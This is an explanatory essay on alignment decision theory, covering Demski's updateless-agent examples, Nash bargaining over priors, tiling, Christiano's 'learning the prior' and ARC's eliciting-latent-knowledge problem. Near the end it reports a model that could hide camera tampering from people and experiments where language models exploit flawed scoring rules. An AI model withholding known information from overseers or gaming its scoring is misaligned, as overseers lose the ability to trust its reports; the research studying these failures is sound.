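Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, didn't see why the two candidate priors were a problem for ordinary UDT. He imagined two envelopes, one holding $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation that would reveal which is which. Opening one at random has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950. An updateless AI whose prior connects the envelopes with the computation will therefore finish the computation and open the right one, or leave both alone if it doesn't have time to finish. It never changes its prior, because its policy already includes acting on the result.

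Demski replied with an example about human values, though he thinks the same point applies to priors. Before building an AI, people have worked out that they value either puppies or rainbows, with equal odds. The AI will be able to tell which as soon as it is running. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 in rainbow-world, where people value rainbows. Puppies are harder to make, so filling the universe with them is worth 90 in puppy-world, where people value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing in either world.

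If people care only about what happens in their own world, following the evidence is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, and UDT chooses it. But people who value rainbows may also want them in the world where people value puppies, and people who value puppies may likewise want puppies in both worlds. Always making rainbows then gives 100 from each world if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 0.5 × 200 = 100.

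| Policy | People value only their own world | People value both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Follow the evidence | 95 | 95 |
| Do the opposite of what the evidence supports | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, UDT always makes rainbows, even after the AI has learned that people value puppies. Following the evidence is no better than doing the opposite, because each policy produces one world with rainbows and one with puppies.

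The AI can stop following the evidence even when people care less about the other world than about their own. If the other world counts for a fraction k of their own, always making rainbows is worth 50 × (1 + k) and following the evidence is still worth 95, so the AI stops following the evidence once k is above 0.9.

Demski returned to the example a year later in *Geometric UDT*, which credits Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, with discovering these hypotheses and naming them "nosy neighbors". A utility function in puppy-world can depend on facts about rainbow-world, since someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of it, or there might be mathematical facts about how a world like it would develop. This answers the objection that the hypotheses are confused because a utility function scores only the actual world, and puppy-world contains no rainbow-world to score. Anyone who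 cares about the patterns that appear in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system, whether or not a computer ever displays them, already has values of this kind.

Beliefs can have the same effect. In puppy-world, Omega might simulate rainbow-world and create or destroy puppies depending on what the AI does there. The designer could give every such hypothesis a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may be like this. One reader suggested giving the AI the goal of doing what people in each world appear to value, without trying to maximize anything across worlds. This would restore value learning, but if people care about other worlds, the AI would ignore part of what they value.

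Another reader of *Geometric UDT* thought that always making rainbows was correct. The reader argued that if people are equally happy to have their values satisfied in either world, it doesn't matter which world they are in, so the AI should make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agrees if the even split best describes what people want. But if people have definite values and don't know what they are, he thinks the AI should protect them against the possibility that they value puppies and it makes none.

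### A bargain between hypotheses

Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. He tried something similar on the repeated mugging in 2024. If Omega comes only five times and you start with $500, for example, you choose the number of payments that gives the largest product of your final balances under heads and tails, rather than the largest average.

| Number of payments | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Product |
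|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

UDT with even odds pays all five times and ends with an average balance of $25,250. The product is largest with two payments. Demski calls this a rough sketch. The tails side gains nothing by paying, so it would agree to pay only as part of a larger bargain that also offered it something.

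*Geometric UDT* develops the idea. The designer divides the prior into hypotheses and chooses a fallback policy π₀, normally the one an updateful agent would follow. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximizes the product, over all hypotheses h, of the gains compared with the fallback:

Π_h [EU_h(π) − EU_h(π₀)]

EU_h is the expected utility if h is true. Economists call this method the Nash bargaining solution. It considers only policies for which EU_h is at least as high as under the fallback for every hypothesis h, so overwhelming evidence for puppies keeps the agent from sacrificing the puppy hypothesis even if rainbows take fewer resources to make.

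In the original example, bargaining doesn't change the result. Every extra rainbow under one hypothesis means fewer puppies under the other, so the result stays at 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Doing the opposite of what the evidence suggests gives the same amounts, and the rule doesn't favour either policy.

A deal is possible with different payoffs, for example if rainbows are worth 120 in puppy-world, puppies are worth 95 in rainbow-world, and the other numbers stay the same.

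| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 185 | 92.5 |
| Always make rainbows | 220 | 0 | 110 |
| Follow the evidence | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Do the opposite | 120 | 95 | 107.5 |

UDT always makes rainbows. Bargaining excludes that policy because it yields less than 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Of these four policies, bargaining chooses doing the opposite of what the evidence suggests, which is better under both hypotheses than following the evidence. An agent using ordinary UDT would make the same choice if it gave the puppy hypothesis a weight of 55% instead of 50%, because that policy would then average 106.25, against 101.75 for always making puppies and 99 for always making rainbows. Demski calls the prior with the 50% weight the honest prior and the one with the 55% weight the fair prior. An agent that uses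 the fair prior is still updateless, but its weights come from the bargain as well as from what its designers believed.

In the discussion, Demski argued that people know this method is better by their true values, whatever those are. That is true if the alternative is the updateful policy, but not if it is always making rainbows, which gives 220 instead of 120 if people value rainbows. The designer would be accepting a lower average in exchange for a guarantee.

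The method also fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Anything good under one is bad under the other, so the product is zero at best, and the agent has no reason to choose an improvement that is neutral under both and good under all the others. A very broad set of hypotheses will contain an opposite for every hypothesis in it. Demski suggests bargaining only among a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values, but somebody would have to choose the coalition.

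### Would the agent build successors like itself?

An agent that bargains or learns in these ways still has to want to keep doing so. Demski calls this the tiling problem and invites others to work on it in *Seeking Collaborators*. The problem is to find properties that an agent will preserve when it modifies itself or builds a successor. Demski sees it as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another.

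The imaginary Bayesian claimed that any agent that departs from UDT has a reason to rewrite itself to be updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would not rewrite itself. He also expected an agent with a broad prior to rewrite itself out of ignorance. If people can see that UDT may fail to learn, a rational agent can see it too.

One reader thought that an updateless agent would probably not want an updateless successor even in principle, based on Finnveden's argument in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* about agents that use evidential decision theory. Such an agent cooperates with others whose choices resemble its own, because its cooperation is evidence that they will cooperate too. Finnveden argues that it would build a successor that benefits those whose choices were correlated with the original agent's at the time.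 The successor would not cooperate in this way with agents whose choices became correlated with its own later.

Suppose a person is programming an AI that will meet an alien AI in a thousand years. Each AI loses 1 if it cooperates and gains 3 if the other does. When they meet, the two AIs may reason so similarly that each expects to gain 3 − 1 = 2 by cooperating. But the person's decision today may have no connection with what the alien AI does. The person then calculates that the AI would only lose 1 by cooperating, and programs it not to, although it would cooperate if left to its own reasoning.

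Demski answered that every result of this kind rests on assumptions, and that the disagreement was about which are acceptable. If the world responds only to an agent's policy, and not to how or when the agent arrived at it, the person's decision and the AI's later decision must be connected to everything else in the same way. The reader agreed that this assumption would rule out the example but called it a big one. It seems doubtful here, since a human decision probably resembles other humans' decisions more than it resembles an alien machine's.

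Demski and colleagues' theorem that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself came later and relies on a similar assumption. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes a version for an agent that chooses one act at a time. The agent must have a coherent prior and be logically omniscient, meaning it already knows every mathematical consequence of its beliefs. An agent that still has to calculate a digit of pi doesn't qualify, and *Tiling Without Omniscience* proposes a weaker requirement. The theorem assumes that the agent judges successors by its existing prior, so it doesn't show that the designers chose the right prior.

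Demski has since turned to a related question about updateful agents. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, says in its profile *Abram Demski* that one logical inductor in his model represents human progress in science and philosophy, and another represents an AI's progress. He wants to know when one should trust the other. The people with two candidate priors face a similar question, because they must decide whether to accept an AI's view of which prior is theirs.

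### Learning the prior from human judgements

In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way to use people's prior without asking them to write it down. The proposal concerns prediction by neural networks and doesn't involve UDT. People train a network on a set D of examples with known answers, then use it to answer a set D* of new questions. How the network generalizes depends on an implicit prior, which comes from details of its design and training. Christiano considered this a safety problem because the network's conclusions may be nothing like what a person would believe after seeing the same examples.

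If D is small, a person can read it and answer the new questions, D*. If D* is too large for one person, people can answer a random sample of its questions and train a network to imitate them on the rest. The network then gets the same kind of question in training and in use, and human beliefs determine how the lessons from D apply to D*.

The hard case is when D is too large for anyone to read. Christiano's solution is to look for a text, Z, that contains the background knowledge a person would need. People judge how plausible Z is, which gives Prior(Z). They also judge how probable answer y is for question x if Z is true, which gives P(y | x, Z). Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, and a search finds the Z with the highest value of

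log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum covers the examples in D. People then use the winning text to answer a sample of the questions in D*, and a network learns to imitate those answers. The formula is ordinary Bayesian updating written in logarithms, and people only have to judge one text and one example at a time.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, restates it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* and illustrates it with pictures of dogs. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some huskies in D* are on grass. The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any picture with a lot of white at the bottom" fit D equally well, so a network might learn the second.

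If people consider the first rule 1,000 times more plausible, it scores higher by log 1,000, or about 6.91, so the search chooses it. Evidence can still outweigh their judgment. If D contained ten more pictures, and the second rule gave each of their labels twice the probability that the first did, the second rule would gain 10 × log 2, or about 6.93, and score slightly higher.

This is closer to the statistician's sense of "prior" than to an updateless agent's. People who judge Z have already seen many dogs and a lot of snow, so their judgements reflect a lifetime of observation. The method also uses those judgements to update on D. It could therefore help an AI learn what people believe, but it wouldn't determine which bargains the AI should keep after learning that one side has nothing to gain.

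Christiano noted at the outset that finding a good Z might be much harder than training an ordinary network on D, and that people relying on a few pages of notes might do worse than someone who had spent years with the data. He hoped that Z could grow to the size of a library if AI systems helped people by debating what it implied or by breaking questions into smaller ones. Barnes adds that words may be a poor way to convey some kinds of knowledge, such as how proteins fold. Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, but then people would have to notice if a part was mislabeled, such as a snow detector labeled as a husky detector.

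In the discussion, one reader also imagined a network that trains on N questions, then answers 10N more from the same source, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a disastrous answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a disaster and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method ensures only good average performance and needs something else to deal with rare failures. Another reader asked how anyone could learn a safe prior with networks whose own implicit prior might be unsafe, since whatever distorted the implicit prior could also distort the learned one.

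Barnes called the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Christiano later became less optimistic about compressing what a network knows into something people can read. He thought a Z good enough to compete with the network would have to look a lot like the network's own weights, and that the task of finding one might only be the original problem restated.

His group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) went on to study a more direct question in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose a model can predict what a camera will show, and also has information showing that somebody has tampered with the camera. How can people train it to report the tampering? ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* reported that the group could describe a case, for every training strategy it had thought of, in which the model would give a plainly bad answer despite having the information to give a better one.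 Researchers are still working on the problem. Friedl and colleagues (2026) define it precisely using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions and information depend on each other.

Some recent experiments come close to Christiano's idea of storing what a system learns as readable text. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026) improved a language model's performance by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. They used three tasks with flawed scoring rules that the model could exploit. Rewritten instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described it in plain English, so an editor could remove those lines and keep the useful ones. One reader saw big similarities to imitative generalization and knew of no earlier experiments on it.

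In two of the three tasks, no set of readable instructions scored as well as ordinary training of the weights, which supports Barnes's worry that words can't express everything a network learns. The experiments also left out the part of Christiano's proposal that concerns priors. The search chose instructions by their scores alone, without using anyone's judgement of how plausible they were.
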